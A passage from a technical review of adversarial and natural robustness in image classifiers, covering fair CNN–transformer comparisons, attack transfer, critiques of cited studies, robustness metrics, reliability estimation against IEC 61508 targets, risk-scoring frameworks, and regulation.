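- The adversarial training, including its norm, budget and loss. A model trained for a budget of 8/255 will normally beat one trained for 2/255 when the test uses 8/255.
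- Clean accuracy, which is the ceiling for robust accuracy. If it cannot be matched, the tester should report both figures.
- Input scaling. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, point out that some software rescales the pixels for MobileNet from 0–255 to between −1 and 1 before they reach the model. An attack with a budget of 1 then does as much as a budget of about 128 on the original scale.
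- Attack strength. The attack should be equally well suited to each model, and the test should cover several budgets because rankings can change with the budget.
- The number of seeds. Small digit-reading networks that differed only in their seeds varied by up to 83 points in certified robustness.

Identical training settings do not always make a comparison fair, because they may suit only one of the architectures. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with ResNet-50's settings, its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points and its accuracy under PGD by 8.4. When they gave ResNet-50 the transformer's optimiser, its adversarial training collapsed.

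*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) makes a related objection to their comparison. They cut DeiT's training from the usual 300 epochs to 100 and removed some of its normal training techniques, which made it perform significantly worse. The paper instead leaves each model's standard training unchanged. This is more useful for choosing among finished models, but it can't show whether the architecture or the training caused a difference. To isolate the architecture, it seems fairest to give each design the same amount of tuning and the optimiser that suits it.

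### Convolutional networks and transformers with matched training

When training is roughly matched, neither convolutional networks nor transformers are consistently more robust to attack. ResNet-50 with GELU and DeiT-S were almost equally robust. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, likewise attributes early claims that transformers are more robust to comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks.

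*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for larger models. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, each with about 197 million parameters and 300 epochs of adversarial training, have robust accuracies of 60.1% and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The test used 1,000 images, so the gap is 22 images and could easily be due to chance. ResNet-101 scores 42.2% and ViT-B, a plain vision transformer, scores 49.7%, but ResNet-101 has about half as many parameters as ViT-B and had a shorter training schedule.

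New training methods can also change how architectures rank in robustness. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 method that made vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Architecture was also a poor predictor of data leakage, which was more closely related to overfitting.

The evidence that transformers are more robust is stronger for natural changes. DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9.9 points on ImageNet-C, and further tests by Bai and colleagues suggested that attention was the main reason. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) found that ResNet-50 was still less robust to unfamiliar images when both models had DeiT's full 300-epoch training. However, ResNet-50 is an old design, so these results may not apply to newer convolutional networks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also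 favors transformers, based on a measure of which spatial frequencies a model relies on, but notes that the best convolutional networks can achieve comparable error rates.

### Architecture, pre-training and fine-tuning

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares many more models. It adapts each of 40 pre-trained networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, to six small image collections, such as aircraft and satellite photographs. It uses two forms of adversarial training and three schedules: 50 epochs, 5 epochs, and 50 epochs that train only the final layer. This gives 1,440 trained models. The paper tests each on ordinary images, on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, and on common corruptions such as blur. Training used only L-infinity attacks, not the other attacks or the corruptions.

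Besides the classic form of adversarial training, the paper uses TRADES, which minimises

$$L = L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\, KL\left(f(x) \,\|\, f(x')\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image x. The second, weighted by β, measures how much the model's probabilities change on the attacked version x′.

After 50 epochs, the best combination was ConvNeXt-B with TRADES, which had an average accuracy of 66% over the 30 combinations of data set and type of change. The paper concludes that convolutional networks with supervised pre-training on large data sets often perform best. However, this ConvNeXt-B had different pre-training from most of the other models, so the table compares models of similar size with the same type of pre-training, all trained with TRADES for 50 epochs. The averages come from the paper's full results.

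| Pre-training | Parameters | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ImageNet, then standard ImageNet | 80–90 million | ConvNeXt-B 57% | Swin-B 60%, ViT-B 26% |
| Standard ImageNet | 80–90 million | ConvNeXt-B 55% | ViT-B 42% |
| Standard ImageNet, adversarial | 80–90 million | ConvNeXt-B 55% | ViT-B 31% |
| Standard ImageNet | 25–30 million | ConvNeXt-T 52%, ResNet-50 30% | Swin-T 33%, ViT-S 30%, DeiT-S 23% |

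ConvNeXt outperforms the plain transformers in every row, but Swin-B slightly outperforms ConvNeXt-B in the only row that includes both. The two convolutional networks in the last row differ by 22 points, so whether a network is convolutional is a poor predictor of its robustness.

Pre-training and the choice of loss made just as large a difference. With TRADES, ViT-B averaged from 18% to 51%, depending on its pre-training. CoaT-tiny, a small hybrid of the two designs, averaged 53% with TRADES and 20% with classic adversarial training.

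The top model also changed with the training schedule. It was an adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt-T after five epochs, and an adversarially pre-trained DeiT-S, a transformer, when only the final layer was trained. These rankings use the Borda score, which gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each test. The ConvNeXt-B that ranked first after 50 epochs was 57th of 80 by Borda score after five epochs, but sixth by average accuracy. A few high accuracies can raise a model's average even if it does badly on most tests.

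The paper also recommends hybrids for small models, but that result depends on how it classifies EdgeNeXt, one of the best small networks. Its tables list EdgeNeXt as convolutional in one place and hybrid in another. Small hybrids have an average Borda score of 1,077, against 645 for small convolutional networks, if EdgeNeXt is counted as a hybrid, but 888 against 847 if it is counted as convolutional. EdgeNeXt combines convolutional and transformer designs, so "hybrid" is the better label, but the recommendation is weak because it depends on one network.

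Each of the 1,440 models was trained only once, so the variation between seeds is unknown. Every configuration was tuned for 140 minutes, which allows fewer trials for a large network than for a small one. The training sets contained only about 1,000 to 7,000 images, and the rankings may differ with more data.

### Transfer of attacks between models

Awad and colleagues tested how well adversarial examples made on one model (the surrogate) work against another (the target), and how the surrogate's training affects the result. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and obtained ordinary versions from a public library. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both its adversarially trained and ordinary versions.

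The attack follows gradients averaged over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, which helps it transfer between architectures. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the figures below are average accuracies on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Source of the attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
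| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced more damaging attacks than ordinary ones on both kinds of target. A tester who used only ordinary surrogates would have measured the defended targets' accuracy under attack at 48%, but an attacker with a better surrogate could reduce it to 13%. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models rely on features that many models share, such as an ostrich's head and legs, whereas ordinary models rely more on fine texture.

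Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by about the same amount on both kinds of target, 52 points for ordinary models and 51 for adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained targets ended with lower accuracy because they were less accurate to begin with. The paper describes attacks from one adversarially trained model on another as the most effective, which is true of the final accuracy but not of the drop in accuracy.

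The attack budget was also eight times the 2/255 used in adversarial training, so the defence's failure is unsurprising. The comparison between surrogates is still fair because attacks from both kinds had the same budget, but it doesn't show how well attacks transfer at the budget the defence was designed for.

There were exceptions among closely related models. Adversarial examples generated with an ordinary ViT-Tiny reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ViT-Base to 33.9%, while those generated with the adversarially trained ViT-Tiny reduced it only to 39.5%.

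The choice of surrogate can also reverse a ranking of architectures. ViT-Base was the most robust of the eight defended targets, with an accuracy of 21.5%, when the attack came from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but the least robust, at 6.9%, when it came from an adversarially trained ViT-Tiny. Three of the four surrogate architectures were convolutional, so an average over all of them makes ViT-Base look more robust than it would with an even mix. An even mix would still not show which family is more robust, because the study's convolutional networks and transformers also had different optimisers, schedules and image preparation.

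### Attack success on medical images

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the attack success rate reflects how large or visible a perturbation is. The researchers tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on images of tissue samples, skin lesions and retinas, and on chest X-rays. They used seven attacks at five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, and attacked each model directly and through the other models in its family, which gave 3,500 combinations.

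For each combination, Curl and colleagues compared the attack success rate with the L2 length of the perturbation and with two measures of image quality, structural similarity and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR falls as the average squared change per pixel grows. Attack success had a Pearson correlation of 0.03 with L2 length, −0.04 with PSNR and −0.11 with structural similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. They conclude that attack success is largely independent of perturbation size and visual quality.

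The experiment does not support that conclusion, because the models had ImageNet weights and no training on the medical tasks. An ImageNet classifier has outputs for lions and garbage trucks but none for types of skin lesion. With a new, untrained output layer, it would be guessing, and random guesses among seven lesion types are wrong 86% of the time. Curl and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success for the attack and do not report accuracy without an attack. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 images wrong before an attack and 82 afterwards. The reported success rate would be 82%, although the attack may have changed only two of the 20 correct answers, or 10%.

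Several of their results suggest that this happened:

- Success hardly rose with the budget. When the attack came through another convolutional network, a 16-fold increase in the budget raised it only from 75.5% to 79.0%.
- The surrogate hardly mattered. Attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded 72.0% to 73.5% of the time and attacks on Inception-v3 81.2% to 82.4%, whichever surrogate produced them. In Awad and colleagues' test, the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 varied from 8% to 34% with the choice of surrogate.
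- Six of the seven attacks had almost the same success rate through a surrogate, between 80.5% and 81.4%.

The seventh attack reached 92.3%, but it combines the gradients of all the models in a family, apparently including the target, so it is not really an attack through other models. Direct attacks succeeded more often than attacks through surrogates, so the perturbations had some effect, but there is no way to tell how much.

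A success rate that barely varies cannot correlate strongly with any other measure. The perfect rank correlation of −1.00 between PSNR and L2 length is equally uninformative, because PSNR is calculated from the L2 length for images of a fixed size. Attacks reportedly transferred 91% to 93% of the time between transformers and 72% to 82% between convolutional networks, but this difference may reflect how often each model was wrong before the attack.

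Perturbation size clearly matters for properly trained models. Under AutoAttack, Bai and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 was 17.8% accurate at a perturbation budget of 0.001 and 0% accurate at 4/255. Curl and colleagues are still right that testers should report perturbation size alongside the attack's success rate. To test their main claim, they would need to fine-tune the models on each medical task and count only the images that a model classified correctly before the attack.

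### Rank correlation between measures

Scores with different units can still be compared by the order in which they put the same models. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose an attack ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a noise test ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Pairwise agreement is 80%, because eight of the ten pairs are in the same order.

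Wang and colleagues compared the measures on 14 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers. The table shows how often each measure agreed with the ranking from 50-step PGD. For measures that used ten images per model, the figure is an average over two image sources.

| Measure | Pairwise agreement with PGD |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 96.7% |
| Structural gradient alignment | 87.0% |
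| CLEVER | 82.3% |
| Linearised robustness | 75.7% |
| GREAT, a score from confidence margins | 47.7% |
| One-step attack | 40.7% |

PGD and AutoAttack disagreed on only three of the 91 pairs (Spearman correlation 0.98), even though the PGD test used twice the budget. This agreement is reassuring but not surprising, since AutoAttack contains two versions of PGD.

The figure for the one-step attack is partly an artefact. With ten images, the attack can give only 11 different scores, so some of the 14 models must tie, and Wang and colleagues count ties as disagreements. GREAT normally uses generated images from the model's own task, but here it used unrelated photographs.

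Gradient scores may also favour some architectures. Wang and colleagues found that gradients are continuous in convolutional networks and Swin but patchy in plain vision transformers, where the gradient score agreed less well with attack results. In a separate group of seven image-text models, PGD ranked one vision transformer first, while the gradient score usually ranked it fifth. A plain transformer's low gradient score may therefore reflect the pattern of its gradients more than its vulnerability to attack.

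*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares attacks with natural corruptions. Across 80 configurations, the average rank correlation between its five kinds of test was 0.80, but only 0.61 among small networks. Accuracy on ordinary images correlated most strongly with accuracy on corrupted images and least with accuracy under L1 attacks. The averages use absolute values, so a correlation of −0.8 would count as strong agreement.

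A high correlation can also come from mixing very different models. Suppose two measures both rank five defended models above five undefended ones, but their orders within each group are unrelated. The correlation over all ten models is still about 0.76, even though neither measure helps predict how the other ranks the defended models.

None of these studies computes all four types of score (gradient, noise, attack and certified) on the same models. Certified scores are the hardest to include, and a ranking based on them may partly reflect how easy each network is to verify.

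### A procedure for comparing architectures

1. State the changes that matter in use, including the norm, several budgets and the types of natural corruption.
2. Choose architectures of similar size. To draw conclusions about a whole family, include at least two designs from it.
3. Give every model the same pre-training data, the same task data and adversarial training with the same budget. Allow equal tuning time, and tune on images that are not in the test set.
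4. Train each architecture with at least five seeds.
5. Put any rescaling of pixels inside the model, so that a budget means the same thing for all of them.
6. Measure accuracy without an attack. Compute attack success rates only over images that the model originally classified correctly.
7. Run AutoAttack and at least one attack adapted to each architecture, and keep the lowest accuracy for each budget. For attacks through surrogates, use adversarially trained surrogates from every family.
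8. Compute the gradient, noise and, where possible, certified scores for the same models. Report rank correlations separately for defended and undefended models.
9. Compare the gap between architectures with the variation between seeds.

For example, suppose five seeds of architecture A have robust accuracies of 52%, 55%, 50%, 54% and 49%, and five seeds of B have 49%, 53%, 47%, 51% and 50%. The averages are 52% and 50%, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 5.5 points. A may be better, but the results are also consistent with B being slightly better, so the operator should either train more seeds or choose on other grounds, such as speed or clean accuracy.

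## From robustness scores to the reliability of a deployed system

Even a fair comparison of architectures shows only which model does better on a given test. To estimate how often a model will fail in use, an operator also has to know how often each condition occurs and what the rest of the system does when the model is wrong. Deliberate attacks need separate treatment because attackers choose the conditions.

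### Operational profiles

An operational profile is a list of the conditions a system will meet, with the share of real use that each one makes up. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act, such as an obstacle appearing in front of a vehicle. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on the next one. If the conditions cover every case and don't overlap,

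$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i P(\text{condition } i) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition } i)$$

Suppose a vehicle's camera has to detect obstacles in three kinds of weather:

| Condition | Share of demands | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Rain | 9% | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Glare | 1% | 0.02 | 0.00020 |
| All | 100% | | 0.00038 |

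The camera fails about once in 2,600 demands. Glare accounts for over half of the failures although it affects only one demand in 100. Halving the failure rate in glare would cut the overall rate by 26%, compared with 12% for halving the failure rate in clear weather.

A plain average of the three failure rates is 0.007, more than 18 times the true total. Benchmarks that weight every corruption equally, such as ImageNet-C, produce this kind of average. The total also depends on where the system is used. If the same camera operates in glare on 5% of demands and in clear weather on 86%, its failure probability triples to about 0.0012, even though the model's robustness scores do not change.

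The failure rates are reliable only to the extent that the test images match real conditions. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the training and test data with samples from the place where the system will operate.

### Estimates built from local robustness

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same sum to tiny regions of the input space, called cells, instead of kinds of weather:

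$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input from that cell. The second number is one minus the probabilistic robustness of the cell. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
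2. Estimate each Opᵢ from data with kernel density estimation, which replaces every data point with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps together.
3. Give each cell a label and test the model on random points inside it. A cell that contains data takes the label of that data. An empty cell takes the model's own most common answer. A cell that contains data with two different labels counts as a complete failure.
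4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add the results.

Dong and colleagues tried this on three synthetic data sets in which each input is a point in a square.

| Data set | Error rate on test data | Average failure rate, all cells equal | Failure rate weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge set from Siemens | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
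| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

The profile matters most for the Siemens set, in which many inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, where the model makes most of its mistakes.

All three estimates are well below the test error, which is worrying because the test error is already an unbiased estimate of λ if the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to the models' robustness. Step 3 is probably part of the reason, because a model that is wrong throughout an empty cell gets a perfect score for it. The gap is largest for the sparse data, which fits this explanation. The 97.5% upper limits don't reveal the problem. For the Siemens set, the limit is 0.4899%, only slightly above the estimate of 0.4891%.

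Because photographs have far too many cells to test them all, Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile from the compressed data, and test a random selection of cells around real images. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simulated underwater vehicle. But for a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, it also lowered mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. The estimates suggested that a loss this large can make a system less reliable overall.

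The method depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How far it holds |
|---|---|
| Every input in a cell has the same correct label | Plausible for small cells, but the right size is hard to estimate |
| The data match the operational profile | Often false, because developers tend to balance training data across classes |
| The model beats random guessing in every cell | False wherever the model has a blind spot |
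| Inputs are spread evenly within each cell | Doubtful for natural changes such as lighting |
| The estimates for all cells are independent | Hard to justify, as Dong and colleagues accept; it mainly keeps the mathematics manageable |
| For images, the choice of cells causes most of the uncertainty | Reasonable only if the profile and the failure rates are well estimated |

The assumption about blind spots is the most dangerous for a critical system. If a camera system always misclassifies images with a certain kind of glare and the data contain no examples of it, the method counts the wrong answer as correct. Fixing this requires collecting and labeling images from the missing conditions, because sampling more random points in the same cells would not help.

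### How much testing a target requires

An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by testing the finished system on random demands from the operational profile. If its failure probability is p, it passes n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the operator needs enough demands to bring this down to 5%:

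$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that a system meets a target of 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 47,400 demands. The camera in the example would probably fail about 11 times in 30,000 demands, so it has almost no chance of passing.

If a continuously running system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of surviving t hours is exp(−λt). Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ therefore takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, that is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand systems running day and night would need 342 years.

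These figures are for independent demands. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but consecutive frames are nearly identical and provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate encounters. The count restarts when the developer retrains the model, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

Choosing the test conditions deliberately can reduce the number of tests needed to estimate the failure rate. In the weather example, running about 11% of the tests in glare instead of 1%, and reweighting the results afterwards, roughly halves the number needed for a given precision. The operator needs a rough idea of the failure rate in each condition beforehand to choose these shares.

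### Targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. The table gives these limits and the amount of failure-free testing needed to show with 95% confidence that a system meets each one.

| Level | Limit per demand | Demands needed | Limit per hour, for frequent or continuous use | Hours needed |
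|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

At 0.00038 failures per demand, the camera would meet the limit for SIL 3 but not SIL 4. That is not enough for approval at SIL 3, because the limit covers the whole safety function, including the brakes, and the standard also has requirements for how developers build and check the system.

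*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic tests of software, and highly recommends them for validation at SIL 4, but recognises that they can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, cite a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some critical equipment in civil aircraft. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish such levels for any software, because the tests would take far too long. Machine learning makes this problem worse, because engineers cannot easily make up for the limits of testing by reading the program and reasoning about what it does.

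Other evidence can shorten a test if the assessor gives it a numerical weight. Suppose an assessor believes, before testing, that there is an 80% chance that the failure probability is 0.00001 and a 20% chance that it is 0.001. After 3,000 demands without a failure, Bayes' rule raises the 80% to about 99%. That is a tenth of the testing normally needed for the 0.0001 target. But if the worse possibility is 0.0002 instead of 0.001, the same test raises the 80% only to 88%. Dong and colleagues suggest that local robustness could supply the starting belief. Robustness scores would then contribute to the reliability argument, but a score that was too high would shorten the test that might have exposed the error.

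Direct testing is often feasible for modest reliability targets. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that operators should measure software reliability where they can. He expects that standards won't require this because it isn't always practical, so an operator who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

### Why attackers break the arithmetic

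The operator could add "under attack" to the profile as a fourth condition, but its share of demands would not be as stable as that of rain. If attacks succeed 60% of the time and affect one demand in 100,000, they add 0.000006 to the failure probability, which is less than 2% of the camera's total. If they affect one demand in 100, they add 0.006, about 16 times as much as all the natural failures together. The share could jump this much as soon as someone publishes the attack or finds a way to profit from it. The operator cannot predict such a jump from past data, although the attacker's costs give some indication.

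Attacks can also cause many failures at once. In a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, ordinary failures are usually scattered over time, so the operator can investigate the first few. If every vehicle runs the same model, an attack that works on one will probably work on them all on the same day.

### Weighting scenarios by likelihood and damage

One response is to include attacks in the sum anyway and to weight each scenario by the harm it would cause. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, define the risk of a model as

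$$\hat{\rho} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat{\rho}_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

where ρ̂ᵢ is the average damage in scenario i and αᵢ is the scenario's weight, such as its likelihood. Their main example is a self-driving car in a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that someone has altered a street sign. The damage depends on the situation. Failing to see a pedestrian is worse if the car also believes that the pedestrian is standing on drivable road.

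Suppose each natural failure of the camera causes one unit of damage, which gives a risk of 0.00038 per demand. Suppose also that attacks affect 0.1% of demands and succeed half the time, and that each success causes ten units of damage because attackers pick the worst moment. Attacks then add 0.005, or 13 times the natural risk. If only 0.001% of demands are under attack, they add 0.00005, about an eighth of the natural risk. The result depends mostly on the share of demands under attack, which nobody can measure.

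It may be more useful to calculate the attack rate at which the decision would change. Here, attacks cause as much damage as natural failures when they affect about one demand in 13,000. The operator then only has to judge whether attacks are likely to be more or less common than that.

Schwerdtner and colleagues tested their method on 20 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with simulated sensor faults, random noise, rain, fog and three attacks. They store the result for each scenario separately, so a user can change the weights later without running the model again. However, they didn't test the weighting, because they calculated risk as an unweighted average over the scenarios. They also measured how often the predicted class changed, not damage. The study shows that the calculation is practical, but not that anyone can find good weights or that the weights lead to better choices.

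Networks trained with guided complement entropy, an alternative loss, resisted the three attacks better but were no better under the other changes. All three attacks follow gradients, so the improvement could come from gradient masking and needs to be confirmed with a stronger attack.

### FRAME

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, avoid estimating how often attacks occur. They estimate how feasible each attack is for a particular kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. A developer who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about it, and the rest is automatic. For each type of attack, the program combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

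- Feasibility, F, depends on what the attacker can reach, such as the training data or the model's confidence scores.
- The success rate, R, comes from published experiments on similar systems.
- Impact, I, reflects how severe the owner considers the consequences.

Digital and physical versions of an attack have separate feasibilities and success rates. The score is

$$S = 10 \times I \times \left[1 - (1 - F_d R_d)(1 - F_p R_p)\right]$$

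with a maximum of 10. Suppose the digital version has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.75, and the physical version has 0.5 and 0.4. The bracket is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and an impact of 0.9 gives a score of 6.1.

The paper's formula for impact contains an error. It subtracts the severity of each consequence from 1 and multiplies the results, so a more severe consequence lowers the score, although the text describes the opposite. Subtracting the product from 1 would make the formula match the description.

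Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware filter and a satellite communication system. For a model that ranks product reviews in an online shop, the greatest threat, with a score of 5.98, was an attacker who submits many versions of a review to learn which ones rank highly. Attacks that slow the system down scored below 3. The people who worked on the systems agreed with the rankings, and three specialists in attacks on machine learning gave an average accuracy rating of 9 out of 10.

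The specialists' ratings are weak evidence of FRAME's accuracy because they saw its results before rating them, when a plausible list is easy to approve, and they agreed on the ratings as a group. It would be better to have the specialists rank the attacks independently before seeing FRAME's results, then compare their rankings with FRAME's and with a simple checklist. Data on real incidents would be better still.

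The published success rates are also uncertain. A language model extracted them from research papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. Researchers usually report attacks that work, under conditions they control, so the rates may be too high for a real system. The rates may also be too low for an attacker who adapts to the system.

FRAME's scores are useful for ranking the threats to one system, but not for deciding whether the system is safe enough. FRAME takes the logarithm of each attack's feasibility and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0, so a safeguard that made every attack half as feasible would leave the scores almost unchanged.

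The method for updating scores after a defence can also understate the remaining risk. Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by the attack's success rate after adversarial training, so a score of 6.0 and a new success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the old score already includes the old success rate. If that was 80%, the correct new score is 6.0 × 0.3/0.8, or about 2.3.

### Monitors, redundancy and human checks

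A model's mistake matters only if the rest of the system lets it cause harm. Engineers can trace this with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Dong and colleagues built one for their underwater vehicle. In it, a misclassified object could lead to poor navigation, which could bring the vehicle too close to a pipeline or wind turbine. Possible safeguards included acoustic guidance and keeping the maximum distance whenever the classifier was uncertain.

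**Monitors.** A monitor is designed to detect when the model is likely to be wrong and hand control to something simpler, such as an emergency stop. If it catches 90% of the camera's failures, the failure probability falls from 0.00038 to 0.000038. But conditions that make the model fail often make the monitor miss the failure too. Suppose it catches 99% of failures in clear weather and rain but only half of those in glare. The failure probability is then about 0.0001, and nearly all the remaining failures occur in glare.

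If this monitor also raises a false alarm on 1% of demands, it produces about 36 false alarms for every real failure it catches. Each false alarm triggers an emergency stop, which may itself be dangerous in traffic.

**Redundancy.** Suppose the vehicle has a second detector with the same failure rates, and brakes if either detector sees an obstacle. Both detectors are much more likely to fail in glare, so they will both miss an obstacle more often than the rate given by multiplying their overall failure probabilities, which is about once in 7 million demands. This is true even if the detectors fail independently within each kind of weather.

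| Relationship between the two detectors | Probability that both miss the obstacle |
|---|---|
| Independent overall | 0.00000014 |
| Independent within each kind of weather | 0.0000041 |
| As above, but half of each detector's failures in glare are shared | 0.0001 |

The second figure is 28 times the first, and the third is about 700 times the first. When the detectors share failures, adding the second one reduces the risk by a factor of less than four.

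Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently at life-critical reliability levels, because the versions fail together too rarely to observe. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs are probably even more alike than two such programs. They may also be vulnerable to the same attacks, since adversarial examples often transfer between architectures. A radar or a physical barrier is likely to share fewer failures with a camera-based system than a second image model would.

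When a whole system can't be tested, tests of its components can provide evidence. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) derives a limit on a system's failure probability from failure-free tests of its components.

A person can correct some of a model's mistakes if they have the time, information and authority. A radiologist may have time to review a scan that the model has marked as uncertain, but a passenger cannot check every obstacle at motorway speed. In the practitioner survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, one respondent warned against "rubber-stamping". A reviewer who sees 36 false alarms for every real failure might well start to approve cases without looking. The operator should therefore measure how many errors reviewers catch in normal working conditions, for example by adding known errors to their workload.

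Safeguards can also have weaknesses that no test of the model would reveal. Smith and colleagues point out that an attacker may edit the setting that determines when the system acts or replace the saved model file, which even excellent certified accuracy would not prevent.

### Laws and standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently, but it doesn't set a number for any of them. Owotogbe and colleagues note that providers that breach their obligations may face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type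 of system.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview of assessment methods, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods. Both help an assessor choose and carry out a test, but neither sets a general pass mark.

*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes how the French research programme Confiance.ai fills this gap. The user's requirement sets the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of perturbation. For example, accuracy may fall by at most two points under a certain amount of blur. The engineer blurs the test images and compares the model's results on them with its results on the originals. If the model narrowly fails, the engineer may reduce the blur until it passes. This is a good way to find out how much blur the model can withstand, but the model has still failed the original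 requirement.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, calls for developers to derive requirements from the vehicle's hazards. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to demonstrate robustness but sets no universal score for it. The numerical limits in aviation and in IEC 61508 apply to failures of a whole function. The developer has to translate them into a requirement for one model, and can use a fault tree to divide the permitted risk among the components.

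Where no numerical limit exists, regulators often compare a new system with something familiar. Dong and colleagues list several such principles. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and US regulators may ask whether a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. British practice is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Dong and colleagues favour human performance as the benchmark for many autonomous systems, but for underwater inspection they found that performance data for human divers and remote operators may be lacking.

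A single threshold for all uses would make little sense. A robust accuracy of 70% could be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but far too low for detecting obstacles. The same number also means something different under another norm or attack. An operator should still set a threshold for each particular system before seeing the test results.

### What a robustness claim must state

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a study of what an audit of AI robustness should cover. They selected 74 papers from 2,890 search results and derived 43 requirements from them, then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". After comments from two respondents, they added a 44th requirement covering models, data and services from outside suppliers.

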